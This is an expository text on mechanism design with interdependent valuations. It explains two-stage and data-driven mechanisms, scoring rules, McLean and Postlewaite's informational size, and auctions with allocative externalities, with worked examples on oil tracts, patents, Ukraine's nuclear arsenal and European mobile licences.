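### Why would anyone report payoffs honestly?

An agent's second report doesn't affect its own payment, so the agent is indifferent between telling the truth and lying. Liu (2018), in *Efficient dynamic mechanisms in environments with interdependent valuations*, points out that if reporting takes any effort, agents would rather leave at this stage.

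Indifference also allows other equilibria. Suppose the buyer of the used good always reports a payoff of 3, whatever the quality. The seller then sells only when the good is worth less than 3 to it, that is, when q is negative, and these are the goods it should keep. The buyer loses money and would stay out if it could, but once it has joined, a different payoff report would not make it better off.

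Collusion is easy for the same reason. If firm 2 reports a profit of 113 instead of 13, firm 2 loses nothing and the designer pays firm 1 an extra 100, which the two firms can share.

Nath and Zoeter (2013), in *A strict ex-post incentive compatible mechanism for interdependent valuations*, call the indifference a major weakness of Mezzetti's design and propose a mechanism meant to make honesty strictly better. One way to do this is to fine the buyer for any gap between the payoff it reports and the payoff predicted from the seller's report. The fine could be the square of the gap. If the seller has been honest, the buyer then does strictly better by being honest too.

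But the fine can also punish the buyer for exposing a lie. Suppose the seller reports a quality of 0.5 when the true quality is 0.2, and the buyer knows what the seller reported. The buyer's true payoff is 3.4, but the predicted payoff is 4. Reporting 3.4 honestly would cost the buyer a fine of 0.36, so the buyer reports 4, and the seller collects 4 instead of 3.4.

Keeping the seller's report secret solves part of the problem. A buyer whose payoff is 3.4 then has no reason to doubt that the seller reported 0.2, so it avoids the fine by reporting 3.4. But if the buyer's payoff is 2.6, it knows that the seller lied, because an honest seller would have kept the good. Any seller's report that led to a sale must have implied a buyer's payoff above 3, so the buyer is safest reporting a payoff above 3 too. The seller then collects more than 3 for a good that was worth 2.8 to it.

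Honesty is therefore an equilibrium with such fines only if the seller expects the buyer to be honest even when honesty costs the buyer money. Subgame perfect equilibrium is a stricter standard, which requires each agent's behaviour to be its best choice after every possible earlier move, including a lie. Mezzetti's mechanism can meet this standard because an indifferent buyer loses nothing by exposing a lie. *Dynamic Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations* (2015), which extends the two reports to decisions over many periods, describes Mezzetti's equilibrium as subgame perfect and distinguishes it from the paper's own equilibrium, in which agents do not see one another's reported signals.

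### Payoffs that arrive too late

The mechanism also works only if agents learn their payoffs while the designer can still adjust the payments. This condition may fail in the sale of a watch, for example, because the seller may know how long the watch will last, but the buyer finds out only when it stops, perhaps decades after the last payment.

The sale of a business fits the theory better. The old owner knows how loyal the customers are, and the new owner sees the resulting profits within a few years. Buyers and sellers of companies already use contracts called earn-outs, in which part of the price depends on later profits. In an earn-out, the buyer itself pays the amount that its profits determine, so it has a reason to understate them or move them to another part of its company, and it keeps only part of the return on any improvement it makes. In the two-stage mechanism, the buyer's payment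 does not depend on its own profits, so it has no reason to hide them, but a third party must cover any difference between what the buyer pays and what the seller receives.

The payoff estimate in the second report only needs to be right on average, because utility is quasilinear and so an agent cares only about its average payment. The fines in the previous sections leave less room for error because they apply to every gap between the reported and predicted payoffs.

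### Waiting for the next decision

Many decisions repeat, and what agents know later can reveal whether they were honest earlier. Liu uses this to avoid payoff reports altogether.

In Liu's example, a government sells drilling licences for two areas, one after the other. Each area holds either 4 or 6 units of oil, and a licence for an area with s units is worth 2s − 1 to firm A and 3s − 6 to firm B. Firm A has tested the first area and firm B the second. Because the areas are adjacent, there is a 75% chance that they hold the same amount.

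With 4 units the licence is worth 7 to firm A and 6 to firm B, so A should have it. With 6 units it is worth 11 to A and 12 to B, so B should. If the government held only the first auction, no payments could give the licence to the right firm in both cases, for the same reason as with the two drillers.

With two auctions, the government can wait until firm B reports on the second area. If firm A gave up the first licence, it then receives 4.5 if firm B reports 4 units and 14.5 if firm B reports 6. When the first area holds 6 units, firm A expects ¼ × 4.5 + ¾ × 14.5 = 12 from giving up the licence, which is more than the 11 it would earn by drilling. When the area holds 4 units, it expects ¾ × 4.5 + ¼ × 14.5 = 7, the same as it would earn by drilling. Payments of 3 and 15 would remove this tie. Firm A would then expect 12 from giving up the licence when the area holds 6 units and 6 when it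 holds 4. These amounts equal the licence's value to firm B, so firm A would strictly prefer the efficient choice in both cases.

Firm B has a reason to report honestly, because its report decides who wins the second licence. If it reports 6 units and wins, the government charges it 11. The licence is worth 12 to firm B if there really are 6 units, but only 6 if there are 4.

Liu's general result covers any number of agents and periods. It requires that an agent's signal in one period help to predict the others' signals in the next. More precisely, the forecast based on one signal must not be a mixture of the forecasts based on the agent's other possible signals. The condition would fail if firm A could also find 5 units and this made 4 and 6 equally likely for firm B, because that forecast is an equal mixture of the other two.

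There are no later reports to check the last decision against, so a one-stage mechanism must be able to handle it, which typically requires one-dimensional signals and single crossing. Otherwise the designer can fix the last decision in advance, ignoring the signals, and the loss from doing so vanishes as the number of periods grows. The correlation condition also fails if a firm's signal includes a drilling cost unrelated to anything its rivals will learn, although Liu can still handle this case if the cost simply adds to or subtracts from the firm's value.

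Liu warns against taking the result at face value. With enough correlation and no last period, the designer can induce honesty under any rule for choosing outcomes, efficient or not, and Liu calls this somewhat unrealistic. The result assumes that everyone knows the exact probabilities linking one period to the next, and that agents are risk-neutral, can bear any loss, and do not collude or default.

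He and Li (2016), in *Efficient dynamic mechanisms with interdependent valuations*, assume that agents' signals are independent but that each agent observes its payoff from the previous period. Their mechanism balances the budget in every period.

A second report can also guide a further decision. In *Truthful Production Uncertainty in Electricity Markets* (2026), each participant first reports a probability distribution over its type and later reports the type itself. The later report affects a second-stage decision, and the payments make honesty a dominant strategy at that stage. In the first stage, participants do best when the market's plan minimizes total expected cost, so a wind farm that exaggerated its likely output would only lead the operator to choose a worse plan.

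### Using data instead of a second report

The designer may be able to observe the consequences itself. In *Data-Driven Mechanism Design*, Bergemann, Bojko and colleagues (2025) study agents who have private information about both their own preferences and a common state of the world. After the decision, the designer estimates that state and uses the estimate to calculate the payments. Agents therefore report only once, before the decision, when their reported preferences still affect which alternative the designer chooses.

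Two-stage mechanisms can be applied to online advertising, because clicks reveal information about users. Suppose a platform can show a user one of two ads, and the user would click on either with the same probability p. Advertiser 1 earns 50 cents from a click. Advertiser 2 earns 20 cents from a click, plus 6 cents whenever the user sees its ad. The platform should show ad 1 if 50p is greater than 20p + 6, that is, if p is above 0.2.

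If only advertiser 2 knows p, it is in the same position as the driller who had tested the tract, and no one-stage mechanism works. Instead, the platform can show ad 1 and, only if the user clicks, pay advertiser 2 the 50 cents that advertiser 1 reported earning per click. The payment averages 50p cents, so advertiser 2 wants the platform to show ad 1 exactly when p is above 0.2.

A single click is a very poor estimate of p, but it is right on average, which is enough here because the advertisers' values are linear in p. Bergemann and colleagues show that the mechanism is exactly efficient in this case, and also when the data reveal the state completely. Honest reporting is then a posterior equilibrium.

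With other valuations, the estimate must become precise. Suppose advertiser 1 makes a sale only if the user clicks on two separate occasions, so its value is proportional to p². If p is 0.2, p² is 0.04, but the square of the click rate among 100 similar users averages 0.0416. This error is inversely proportional to the number of users. Bergemann and colleagues prove that the mechanism is approximately efficient in such cases, and they bound how quickly it approaches full efficiency as the estimate improves.

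They apply the same idea to AI shopping assistants, where users' engagement reveals the relevant information, and to the purchase of goods that firms later sell to consumers on a spot market. In that market, the firms that took part in the mechanism set the prices that generate the data.

Data can remove the problem of indifferent agents, but only if the agents can't tamper with the data. Advertiser 2 earns 50 cents each time somebody clicks on its rival's ad, so it has a reason to click on that ad itself.

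## Correlated information and small agents: how beliefs can be used to elicit signals

Mezzetti's mechanism checks an agent's report against payoffs that arrive later. If signals are correlated, the designer can check the report immediately against the other agents' reports. An agent's beliefs about the others then depend on its own signal, and the designer can pay it for accurate beliefs. The 2001 impossibility theorem rules this out by assuming that signals are independent.

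Suppose two firms compete for a tract that is equally likely to be rich, with oil worth 20 million, or poor, with oil worth 10 million. Each firm privately knows its drilling cost, which is always below 10 million and is independent of the amount of oil. Each has also drilled a test well, whose result is good or bad and is right 80% of the time. The firm with the lower cost should get the tract.

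The government could use the procedure in *Informational size and two-stage mechanisms*. It first asks each firm for its test result and publishes the probability that the tract is rich, which is 94% if both results are good, 50% if they differ and 6% if both are bad. It then holds a second-price auction. If both firms reported honestly, they have the same information about the oil when they bid. Only their costs are still private, so bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy.

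But a firm with a good result can gain by reporting a bad one. Whatever the rival reports, the lie lowers the published probability by 44 percentage points and the rival's bid by 4.41 million. If the lying firm's cost is low enough for it to win anyway, it pays 4.41 million less.

### Paying for accurate beliefs

A firm with a good result believes its rival also has a good result with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, while a firm with a bad result puts this probability at 0.32. Reporting a test result therefore amounts to forecasting the rival's result. A scoring rule is a payment that depends on a forecast and on what then happens, and a well-designed one makes an honest forecast the most profitable.

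Let the forecaster's true probabilities be p_1, p_2 and so on, and let its reported probabilities be q_1, q_2 and so on. If outcome j occurs, it receives f(q_j), so it expects

p_1 f(q_1) + p_2 f(q_2) + ...

The reported probabilities must sum to one, so the forecaster can only shift probability from one outcome to another. At its best forecast, a tiny shift brings no gain, which means that p_j f′(q_j) is the same for every outcome. For the honest forecast to be best whatever the true probabilities are, p f′(p) must be a constant, K. Therefore f′(p) = K/p, and

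f(p) = K ln p + a constant

This is the logarithmic scoring rule. An honest forecast maximizes the expected payment. Reporting q instead of the true belief p changes the expected payment by K times the sum of p_j ln(q_j/p_j). Since ln x is never greater than x − 1, this change is at most K times the sum of (q_j − p_j), which is zero.

In the example, firm 1 receives K ln 0.68 = −0.386K if the two reports match and K ln 0.32 = −1.139K if they differ. With a good result, it expects −0.627K from an honest report and −0.898K from a false one. Lying therefore costs it 0.271K on average, which outweighs the 4.41 million gain from lying if K is about 16.3 million. The firm then pays 6.3 million when the reports match and 18.6 million when they differ. Giving the firm an extra 18.6 million in both cases does not change its incentives, so the government can instead pay each firm 12.3 million if the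 reports match and nothing if they differ.

The method works for any rule for choosing alternatives if there are finitely many signals and no two of an agent's signals give it the same beliefs. The gain from lying is bounded, so a large enough K outweighs it, however many dimensions a signal has. Johnson, Pratt and Zeckhauser used this idea in 1990 to achieve efficiency with finitely many types. According to McLean and Postlewaite's *Implementation with interdependent valuations* (2015), these three economists and Nolan Miller extended the approach to a continuum of signals in 2007, with payments that balance the budget but may be large.

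### Crémer and McLean's bets

Crémer and McLean had already used correlation in 1985 and 1988, but to study how a seller could take the whole surplus from its buyers. They began with an efficient rule that the seller could already implement, so their model included crossing conditions. Honest buyers keep some profit under such a rule, and the seller recovers it by attaching to each possible report a bet on the other buyers' signals. On average, a buyer who reports honestly loses exactly its expected profit on the bet, and a buyer who makes the same report with a different signal loses much more.

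Large enough bets can also deter lies that the original rule would have encouraged, so they can replace single crossing. But like Liu's payments, the bets fail if the beliefs a firm holds after one signal are a mixture of those it holds after the others. Suppose firm 1's test can also be inconclusive, in which case it thinks its rival's result is equally likely to be good or bad. This belief is the average of its beliefs after a good result and a bad one, 0.68 and 0.32. Any bet that loses money on average for a firm with a good result and for a firm with a bad one therefore also loses money on average for a firm with an inconclusive result, so the seller cannot design a bet that is fair for the inconclusive firm but loses money for the other two.

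A scoring rule requires only that firms with different signals hold different beliefs. Under the logarithmic rule, a firm with an inconclusive result expects −0.693K from reporting honestly and −0.763K from claiming a good or bad result. A firm with a good result expects −0.627K from reporting honestly and −0.693K from claiming an inconclusive one. All three types of firm report honestly, but the seller cannot take the whole surplus, because a firm with a conclusive result earns 0.066K more than one without. This doesn't matter to a designer who wants only efficiency.

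### Objections to large bets

Weaker correlation requires larger payments. If each test is right only 55% of the time, a firm with a good result thinks its rival also has a good result with probability 0.505, while a firm with a bad result thinks that probability is 0.495. A firm then gains at most 0.99 million by lying, but the government must offer 99 million for a match to deter it from doing so. Crémer and McLean's method works with any correlation, however slight, only because it puts no limit on the size of the bets.

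The government could recover the rewards it pays by charging an entry fee equal to the average reward, which would be 8.3 million with 80% accuracy. An honest firm would then gain 3.9 million when the reports matched and lose 8.3 million when they differed, so it would break even on average. Firms would have to be willing and able to bear such losses.

Large rewards also encourage spying. If a firm with a good result found out that its rival had a bad one, it would report a bad result too and collect the 12.3 million. Besides honesty, there is another equilibrium in which both firms always report bad results and collect the reward every time.

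In 2004, Neeman made the more fundamental objection that the method for taking the surplus assumes an agent's beliefs identify its preferences. A firm with a good test result has the same beliefs about its rival whether its drilling cost is 3 million or 5 million, so any bet is worth the same to it in both cases. The seller therefore cannot use bets to take the extra 2 million from the low-cost firm.

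This does not harm efficiency, because costs are private values and the second-price auction handles them. The objection matters when an agent has information that affects other agents but does not change its beliefs about them. Suppose firm 1 also knows whether a nearby pipeline will close, which would lower the tract's value to both firms, and nothing firm 2 knows is related to the closure. No scoring rule can reward firm 1 for revealing what it knows about the closure, so the 2001 theorem applies again.

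### Informational size

The rewards do not always have to be large. McLean and Postlewaite show that the size needed depends on how much one agent can change the group's beliefs. In their model there is an unknown state of the world, θ, such as whether the tract is rich. An agent's valuation depends on the alternative, on θ and on its own private information. Other agents' signals matter to the agent only as evidence about θ.

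Let t_i be agent i's true signal, t_i′ a false one and t_−i the signals of everyone else. A false report changes the designer's beliefs about θ by

‖P(· | t_−i, t_i) − P(· | t_−i, t_i′)‖

which is the sum, over all states, of the absolute changes in their probabilities. The informational size of agent i, written ν_i, is the smallest number ε for which

Prob(the change in beliefs is greater than ε, given t_i) ≤ ε

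for every true signal t_i and every false report t_i′. An agent is informationally small if it is unlikely to change the designer's beliefs by much.

With two firms and 80% accuracy, a lie always moves the probability of a rich tract by 44 points and that of a poor tract by 44 points in the other direction. The total change is therefore always 0.88, so each firm's informational size is 0.88, out of a maximum of 1.

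With a third firm, the effect of a lie depends on the other two firms' results. If both have good results, a lie lowers the probability of a rich tract from 98.5% to 80%, for a total change of 0.37, and the change is the same size if both have bad results. If they disagree, the lie lowers the probability from 80% to 20%, for a total change of 1.2. The chance that they disagree is 32%, which is less than 0.37, so each firm's informational size is 0.37.

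An agent's informational size is zero if its signal adds no information about θ to the others' combined signals, as when several firms hold copies of the same survey.

### Why a small agent gains little from lying

In McLean and Postlewaite's generalization of the Groves mechanism, the designer calculates every agent's valuation from all the reports and chooses the alternative with the largest total value. Each agent pays the amount by which its presence lowers the others' total value. Unlike the charge in an ordinary Groves mechanism, this amount depends directly on the agent's own report, because the others' valuations do.

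If agent i lies and the designer chooses k′ instead of the efficient alternative k, agent i ends up with

(the true total value of k′) + (the others' value of k′ at the false beliefs − their value of k′ at the true beliefs) − (the most the others could have had at the false beliefs)

If it is honest, it gets the true total value of k, less the most the others could have had at the true beliefs. The total value of k′ is no greater than that of k, so agent i can gain only from the effect of its lie on the others' calculated valuations. Let M be the most that any alternative can be worth to anyone. Since there are n − 1 other agents, the lie changes their value of k′ by at most (n − 1)M times the change in beliefs. The same limit applies to the most they could have had. Therefore

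gain from lying ≤ 2M(n − 1) × the change in beliefs

The bound is loose. With two firms in the example, it allows a gain of 35 million, while the actual gain is at most 4.41 million. But it holds for any bounded valuations, without a single-crossing condition or a limit on the number of dimensions. If every agent's informational size is small enough, even an agent who knows everyone else's signals is very unlikely to gain more than a tiny amount by lying, so agents have little reason to spy on each other.

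### Small rewards

The remaining gain is small, so a small reward can outweigh it. McLean and Postlewaite add to the generalized Groves payment a reward of

ε × P(t_−i | t_i) / √(the sum of the squares of agent i's probabilities)

where t_i is now the signal that agent i reports, t_−i is what the others report, and the probabilities are those that an agent with signal t_i would assign to the others' signals. This is a spherical scoring rule. Unlike a logarithmic payment, which falls without limit as a reported probability approaches zero, it always lies between 0 and ε.

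With two firms and 80% accuracy, the rule pays 0.905ε if the reports match and 0.426ε if they differ. A firm expects 0.752ε if it reports honestly and 0.579ε if it lies. Honesty is best because the expected reward depends on the angle between the vectors of the agent's true and reported probabilities, and is highest when they point in the same direction.

The size of the incentive depends on how much the agent's beliefs vary with its signal. To measure this, McLean and Postlewaite scale each set of beliefs to length one and take the smallest squared distance between any two, which they call Λ_i. Lying reduces an agent's reward by at least an amount proportional to ε × Λ_i, while the agent's gain from lying in the rest of the mechanism is at most proportional to ν_i. If ν_i is small enough relative to Λ_i for every agent, rewards no larger than ε make honesty exactly optimal on average. No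 agent ever loses by taking part, and the designer's net payments never exceed nε.

If agents' informational size is not small, rewards can still induce truthful reporting whenever Λ_i > 0 for every agent i, but the rewards may have to be large.

### Publishing the information first

The one-stage mechanism requires each agent to report everything it knows. In the tract example, a firm reports its test result and what the tract is worth to it in each state. In the two-stage version, the firm reports its test result, sees the published probability and then reports only its expected value for the tract. With m states and k alternatives, the second report contains k numbers instead of m × k. McLean and Postlewaite (2015), in *A Dynamic Non-direct Implementation Mechanism for Interdependent Value Problems*, also recommend the two-stage version because it protects privacy.

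Honesty is a dominant strategy in the second stage only if everyone was honest in the first. The first-stage reward must therefore also deter a firm from reporting a bad result and then bidding according to what it really knows. The 4.41 million in the example is the gain from this combined strategy.

The first stage has to elicit only the part of an agent's information that is informative about θ. McLean and Postlewaite separate this part from the rest, and an agent's beliefs have to differ only across different values of this part. The first stage therefore still works if two firms with the same test result but different costs have the same beliefs.

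The government does not need to know the tests' exact accuracy, either. If there are two states, it can choose a sufficient reward using the highest and lowest possible accuracies and values. Daddario, McLean and Postlewaite (2023), in *An Assignment Problem with Interdependent Valuations and Externalities*, apply the two stages to spectrum licences whose users interfere with one another. Their firms know nothing about one another's valuations, although everyone must know how the signals are distributed. The method would fail if a buyer's payoff also depended on a cost that only the seller knew, because the second stage would no longer be a private-values problem.

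### From two firms to fifty-one

The table extends the tract example to more firms, all with tests that are 80% accurate. The government pays a firm if its report agrees with the majority, or with its rival's when there are only two firms. The reward is the smallest that deters a firm certain to win the auction from reporting a good result as bad. The average gain is what such a firm would expect to save by misreporting this way.

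| Firms | Informational size | Average gain from lying | Reward for each firm in the majority | Average total rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | $4.41 million | $12.3 million | $16.7 million |
| 3 | 0.37 | $3.18 million | $8.8 million | $22.2 million |
| 11 | 0.12 | $363,000 | $630,000 | $5.6 million |
| 21 | 0.03 | $30,000 | $51,000 | $860,000 |
| 51 | 0.0001 | $26 | $43 | $1,700 |

With two or three firms, the rewards cost more than the oil, which is worth 15 million on average. With 51 firms, even the total of the rewards is negligible, because a single report matters only if the others are almost evenly split, and this hardly ever happens with 50 other tests that are each 80% accurate.

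McLean and Postlewaite prove that this pattern holds generally if the agents' signals are independent draws from the same distribution given the state, and if an agent's beliefs about any one other agent depend on its own signal. Informational size then falls exponentially with the number of agents, n. This is fast enough for the sum of all the rewards to approach zero, even though there are more agents to pay and the bound on each agent's gain grows with n. In their proof, the designer compares each agent's report with that of just one other agent. Daddario and colleagues show that in their setting the total reward can fall faster than 1/n^k for any power k.

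More accurate tests do not make two firms informationally small. If both tests are 99% accurate, each firm's informational size rises to almost 1, because the government cannot tell which firm is right when their reports conflict and is left with a probability of 50%. The necessary reward falls only to 5.2 million per firm, or about 10.2 million in total on average.

With three firms and 99% accuracy, any two firms almost always agree, and when they do, a false report from the third moves the probability by only one percentage point. Informational size falls to 0.02, and rewards of about $304,000 for each firm in the majority are enough. Three parties can therefore be informationally small, but only if each already knows nearly everything the others know.

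Having many agents does not help if one of them is the only source of some information. If only firm 1 has tested a tract, its informational size is the same whether it has one rival or fifty. No other firm's report is related to firm 1's test result, so the designer has nothing to compare firm 1's report with.

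## Allocative externalities: when losers care who wins

In the auctions described so far, a firm that lost got nothing, whoever won. When rival firms bid for a patent or a licence, the losers must then compete with the winner, so they care who it is. These allocative externalities cause problems for ordinary auctions even if nobody has private information. The Groves payment can account for them if each firm knows how much each rival's winning would harm it. But a loser's harm often depends on facts that only the winner knows, and the impossibility theorem then applies.

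### The value of winning depends on who would win instead

Suppose an inventor auctions a patent on a cost-cutting process. The patent would raise firm 1's profit by $10 million. If firm 2 got it, firm 1 would lose $8 million to the stronger competitor, and if firm 3 got it, firm 1 would lose $2 million. Winning is therefore worth $18 million to firm 1 if firm 2 would otherwise win, $12 million if firm 3 would, and $10 million if the inventor would keep the patent. In an ordinary second-price auction, a firm should bid its value, but here firm 1 can't work out its value without guessing what would happen to the patent if it lost.

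Jehiel and Moldovanu show that several guesses can be right. The table gives numbers for their example, in which firms 1 and 2 hurt each other most.

| Winner | Firm 1's payoff | Firm 2's payoff | Firm 3's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 | 10 | −8 | −5 | −3 |
| Firm 2 | −8 | 10 | −5 | −3 |
| Firm 3 | −2 | −2 | 10 | 6 |

In one equilibrium, firms 1 and 2 each expect the other to win if they don't, so both bid 18, while firm 3 bids 15. One of the two wins and pays 18, and both end up 8 worse off than before the auction. Firm 3 loses 5, but it would lose 8 if it outbid them.

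In another equilibrium, firms 1 and 2 both expect firm 3 to win, so they bid only 12. Firm 3 bids 15, wins and pays 12. If firm 1 outbid firm 3, it would pay 15 for a gain of 10 and lose 5, instead of the 2 it loses when firm 3 wins. All three firms are better off than in the first equilibrium, and the patent goes to the firm with the highest total, but the inventor receives 12 instead of 18. The auction rules don't determine which equilibrium the firms will play.

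### Gaining by staying away

If firm 1 expects the expensive race with firm 2, it can do better by not attending. Firm 3, which is willing to pay 15, will then outbid firm 2, which is willing to pay only 12, and firm 1 will lose 2 instead of 8. *Strategic Nonparticipation* (Jehiel and Moldovanu 1996) shows that staying away can help a firm whether it would have won or lost. Its absence changes what the remaining bidders fear, and therefore who wins.

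Suppose a government auctions one licence, which is worth 10 to a newcomer and nothing in itself to two established firms. If the newcomer gets it, each established firm loses 15. Either of them would therefore pay 10 to block the newcomer, but each would rather the other paid.

If all three attend and firm 1 wins at a price of 10, firm 1 would have done better to stay away, because firm 2 would then have faced the newcomer alone and paid the 10 itself. Jehiel and Moldovanu also consider an equilibrium in which the established firms randomize between bidding zero and bidding just above 10, so that the newcomer sometimes wins. An established firm would do better to stay away in that case too. So there is no equilibrium in which all three firms are certain to take part.

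Staying away has a different effect from attending and bidding zero, because if firm 1 attends, firm 2 can hope that firm 1 will pay. To remove that hope, firm 1 has to rule itself out publicly, for instance by letting the deposit deadline pass. A seller can prevent this tactic by keeping the list of bidders secret.

Jehiel and Moldovanu see the same logic in the early-1990s takeover battle for Perrier, the mineral-water company, between the French food group BSN and Italy's Agnelli group. BSN withdrew and sold its minority stake to Nestlé, which took over Perrier. According to *The Economist*, BSN's head feared the Agnellis more than he feared Nestlé. The case fits the theory, but the evidence for BSN's motive comes from a press report.

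A firm may also buy a patent to block a rival and then leave the invention unused. Suppose three firms sell the same good at a price of 10 minus the total quantity, in millions of units. Firms 1 and 2 have a cost of 2 per unit, and firm 3 has a cost of 4. A patent that is useless to firms 1 and 2 would lower firm 3's cost to 3.5. Firm 3's profit would rise by 0.52, and each of the others would lose 0.61. Either of them would therefore outbid firm 3 and shelve the patent, though each would prefer that the other buy it. If the patent lowered firm 3's cost to 3, firm 3 would gain 1.31 and the others would lose 1.19 each, so firm 3 would buy it. Jehiel and Moldovanu suggest that this explains why firms buy patents on moderate improvements and never use them.

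Negotiation may not settle the matter. Jehiel and Moldovanu show that, even if everyone can talk and make side payments, no agreement is stable unless one buyer's own value is at least twice the total harm its purchase would do to the others. Suppose the licence is again worth 10 to the newcomer, whose entry would now cost each established firm 6. If the established firms pay the seller not to sell, all the buyers together can agree not to buy and keep most of that money. If nobody pays the seller, the seller and the newcomer gain by trading. If they trade, the established firms would gain by together paying up to 12 to prevent it.

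### Being paid not to sell

When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine inherited a nuclear arsenal that included 176 intercontinental missiles. Neither Russia nor the United States wanted the weapons, but both feared that somebody else would get them. Ukraine agreed to give them up, and in 1994 it received $350 million in American economic aid and another $350 million for dismantling weapons. Russia reportedly cancelled about $900 million of Ukrainian debt.

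Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996), in *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, ask how a seller in this position can collect the most money. Suppose everyone knows all the payoffs. The seller invites every buyer to take part and announces that, if one refuses, the object will go to whichever other buyer would hurt the absent one most. A buyer will then pay up to the difference between the planned outcome and its worst outcome. Let L_i be firm i's loss in its worst outcome. The seller's revenue is

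L_1 + L_2 + ... + L_n + (the highest total payoff from any sale, or zero if every total is negative)

In the patent example, the worst losses are 8, 8 and 5, and the highest total payoff is 6, so the inventor collects 27, compared with 12 or 18 in the ordinary auction. Firm 3 buys the patent for 15, which is its gain of 10 plus its worst loss of 5. Firms 1 and 2 each pay 6 to lose 2 instead of 8.

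Selling the licence to the newcomer, who values it at 10, would cost the two established firms 15 each, for a total payoff of −20. The government should therefore keep the licence and collect 15 from each established firm for doing so. In both examples, the seller collects whatever the buyers gain over their worst outcomes, so it chooses the outcome that gives them the highest total payoff before payments. Consumers' interests count only if the seller cares about them.

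The case illustrates the theory but does not test it, because Ukraine had other reasons to disarm. One estimate put the cost of maintaining the arsenal at more than $5 billion a year.

The main weakness of the scheme is that the seller may not want to carry out its threats. If one established firm refused to pay, the government would have to sell to the newcomer for at most 10, even though the other established firm would pay up to 15 to prevent the sale. Jehiel and Moldovanu (2000), in *Auctions with Downstream Interaction among Buyers*, call the commitment such procedures require "unrealistically strong" and instead study ordinary auctions with reserve prices and entry fees.

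Resale also weakens the seller's control. Jehiel and Moldovanu describe a model in which each owner can sell the object on until a deadline and nobody can commit to future actions. The final owner is then the same whoever owned it first, but need not be the efficient one. In their example with four firms, ownership by firm 1 has a total value of 6.5 and ownership by firm 2 a total of 6.1, yet firm 2 always ends up with the object because its own gain is larger and the firms it hurts have no say in the sale. If every firm could veto every sale, the outcome would be efficient. Governments that sold radio spectrum avoided the problem by forbidding resale.

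### Harms that only the victim knows

So far, the seller has known every firm's payoffs. Now suppose each firm privately knows its own payoff from every possible outcome, including the harm it would suffer if a rival won. These are still private values, so the Groves payment works, but each firm has to report a payoff for every outcome instead of a single bid.

Suppose a licence is worth 10 to a newcomer, but each of two established firms would lose 6 if the newcomer got it. The newcomer should not get the licence, because the firms' combined loss of 12 exceeds its gain. It would still win a second-price auction, because neither established firm would pay more than 6 to stop it.

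Under the Groves payment, firm 1's charge is the highest total that the others could have had without it, which is 10 − 6 = 4. Firm 2's charge is also 4, and the newcomer's is zero. If all three report honestly, the newcomer stays out and each established firm pays 4 to avoid a loss of 6. If firm 1 pretended that it would lose only 3, the newcomer would get the licence. Firm 1 would then receive the others' total of 4 less its charge of 4, which is zero, and would lose 6. If firm 1's true loss were 3, it would report honestly and let the newcomer in, because exaggerating its loss to keep the newcomer out would cost it 4.

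### Harms that only the winner knows

In the patent model of Jehiel and Moldovanu, a losing firm does not know how much the winner's patent will reduce its profit. Suppose two firms sell the same good at a price of 10 minus the total quantity. Each has a cost of 4 per unit and earns a profit of 4. A patent would lower its owner's cost to a level that only the owner can predict. If firm 1 gets the patent and its cost falls to 1, its profit rises by 12 and firm 2's falls by 3. If its cost falls only to 2.5, its profit rises by 5 and firm 2's falls by 1.75. Firm 2's loss thus depends on firm 1's signal about its new cost, so values are interdependent.

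The Groves payment fails again because it charges firm 1 for the harm to firm 2 but calculates that harm from firm 1's own report. If firm 1's new cost is 1, it can save 1.25 by reporting 2.5, provided it still wins. The designer can fix this with the payments for one-dimensional signals, because firm 1 has only one private number, its cost, and a lower cost raises its own gain by more than it raises the harm to firm 2.

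The repair fails if firm 1 must also make an investment whose size only it knows. If the new cost is 1 and the investment is 7, firm 1 gains 5 net and firm 2 loses 3, for a total of 2. If the new cost is 2.5 and no investment is needed, firm 1 again gains 5, but firm 2 loses only 1.75, for a total of 3.25. Suppose that giving the patent to firm 2 would yield a total of 2.75. Firm 1 should then have the patent in the second case but not in the first. Firm 1's payoff from every outcome is the same in both cases, so no payments based on reports can lead it to behave differently. As with a driller's oil estimate, the size of the harm affects which decision is efficient but not the payoff of the party who knows it.

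A seller who wants revenue faces the same limit. Jehiel and colleagues work out an example with two buyers, each of whom privately knows its own value for the object and the harm its winning would do to the other. The values and harms are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The best mechanism for the seller sells to the buyer with the higher value if that value is above 0.75, and otherwise keeps the object. Because it ignores the reported harms, it makes two kinds of mistakes. It may sell to a buyer with a value of 0.8 that would do harm of 0.95, and it never sells to one with a value of 0.7 that would do harm of only 0.1.

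Even a buyer with no chance of winning pays 0.375. If it stayed out, the seller would give the object to its rival, which would harm the buyer by 0.5 on average. If it takes part, the rival gets the object only a quarter of the time, and the average harm falls to 0.125. The seller's average revenue is about 1.11, more than the object could be worth to either buyer.

### Why externalities lead to the impossibility theorem

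When a bidder cares only about whether it wins, the designer can often summarize its information in one number. With allocative externalities, a losing bidder also cares who wins, so one number is no longer enough. In *Multidimensional Mechanism Design for Auctions with Externalities*, Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1999) describe each bidder by a list of payoffs, one for each possible winner.

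A single bid cannot convey such a list. In their symmetric model of a second-price auction, a buyer bids its own value plus its average loss when somebody else wins. An operator that values a licence at 40 and would lose 30 to one rival and 5 to the other bids 57.5. An operator that values it at 50 and would lose 10 to one rival and 5 to the other also bids 57.5. The auction treats them alike, although the first would lose much more if one particular rival won.

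As long as values are private, a Groves mechanism that collects the full lists avoids this problem. Difficulties arise when the payoffs on one firm's list also depend on what its rivals know, as in the licensing model of Jehiel and Moldovanu from the first section. There, an inventor can license any set of firms, so three firms already give eight possible sets of licensees. Each firm privately knows its own fixed and marginal costs, so its information is multidimensional and matters to the others. These two features generally make efficiency impossible if signals are independent.

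### The European mobile licences

Jehiel and Moldovanu find all these features in the European sales of third-generation mobile licences. Each government held its own sale, some by auction and others by comparing business plans. The licences differed in the population they covered, their spectrum and how quickly operators had to build networks. Licences within a country were substitutes, but licences in different countries were complements, because an operator with licences in several countries could offer a seamless network and bargain harder with equipment makers.

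An operator's profit would depend on how many competitors it faced, whether they were local firms or multinationals, and which licences they held abroad. Each firm had its own forecasts of demand, technology, regulation and operating costs. Some of this information mattered to the other firms too, since a rival's costs affect an operator's profit. If the firms' information was independent, the theorem implies that no auction format could have guaranteed the efficient outcome. Forecasts of demand were probably not independent, since all the firms were predicting the same market. Independence is more plausible for the details of each firm's costs.

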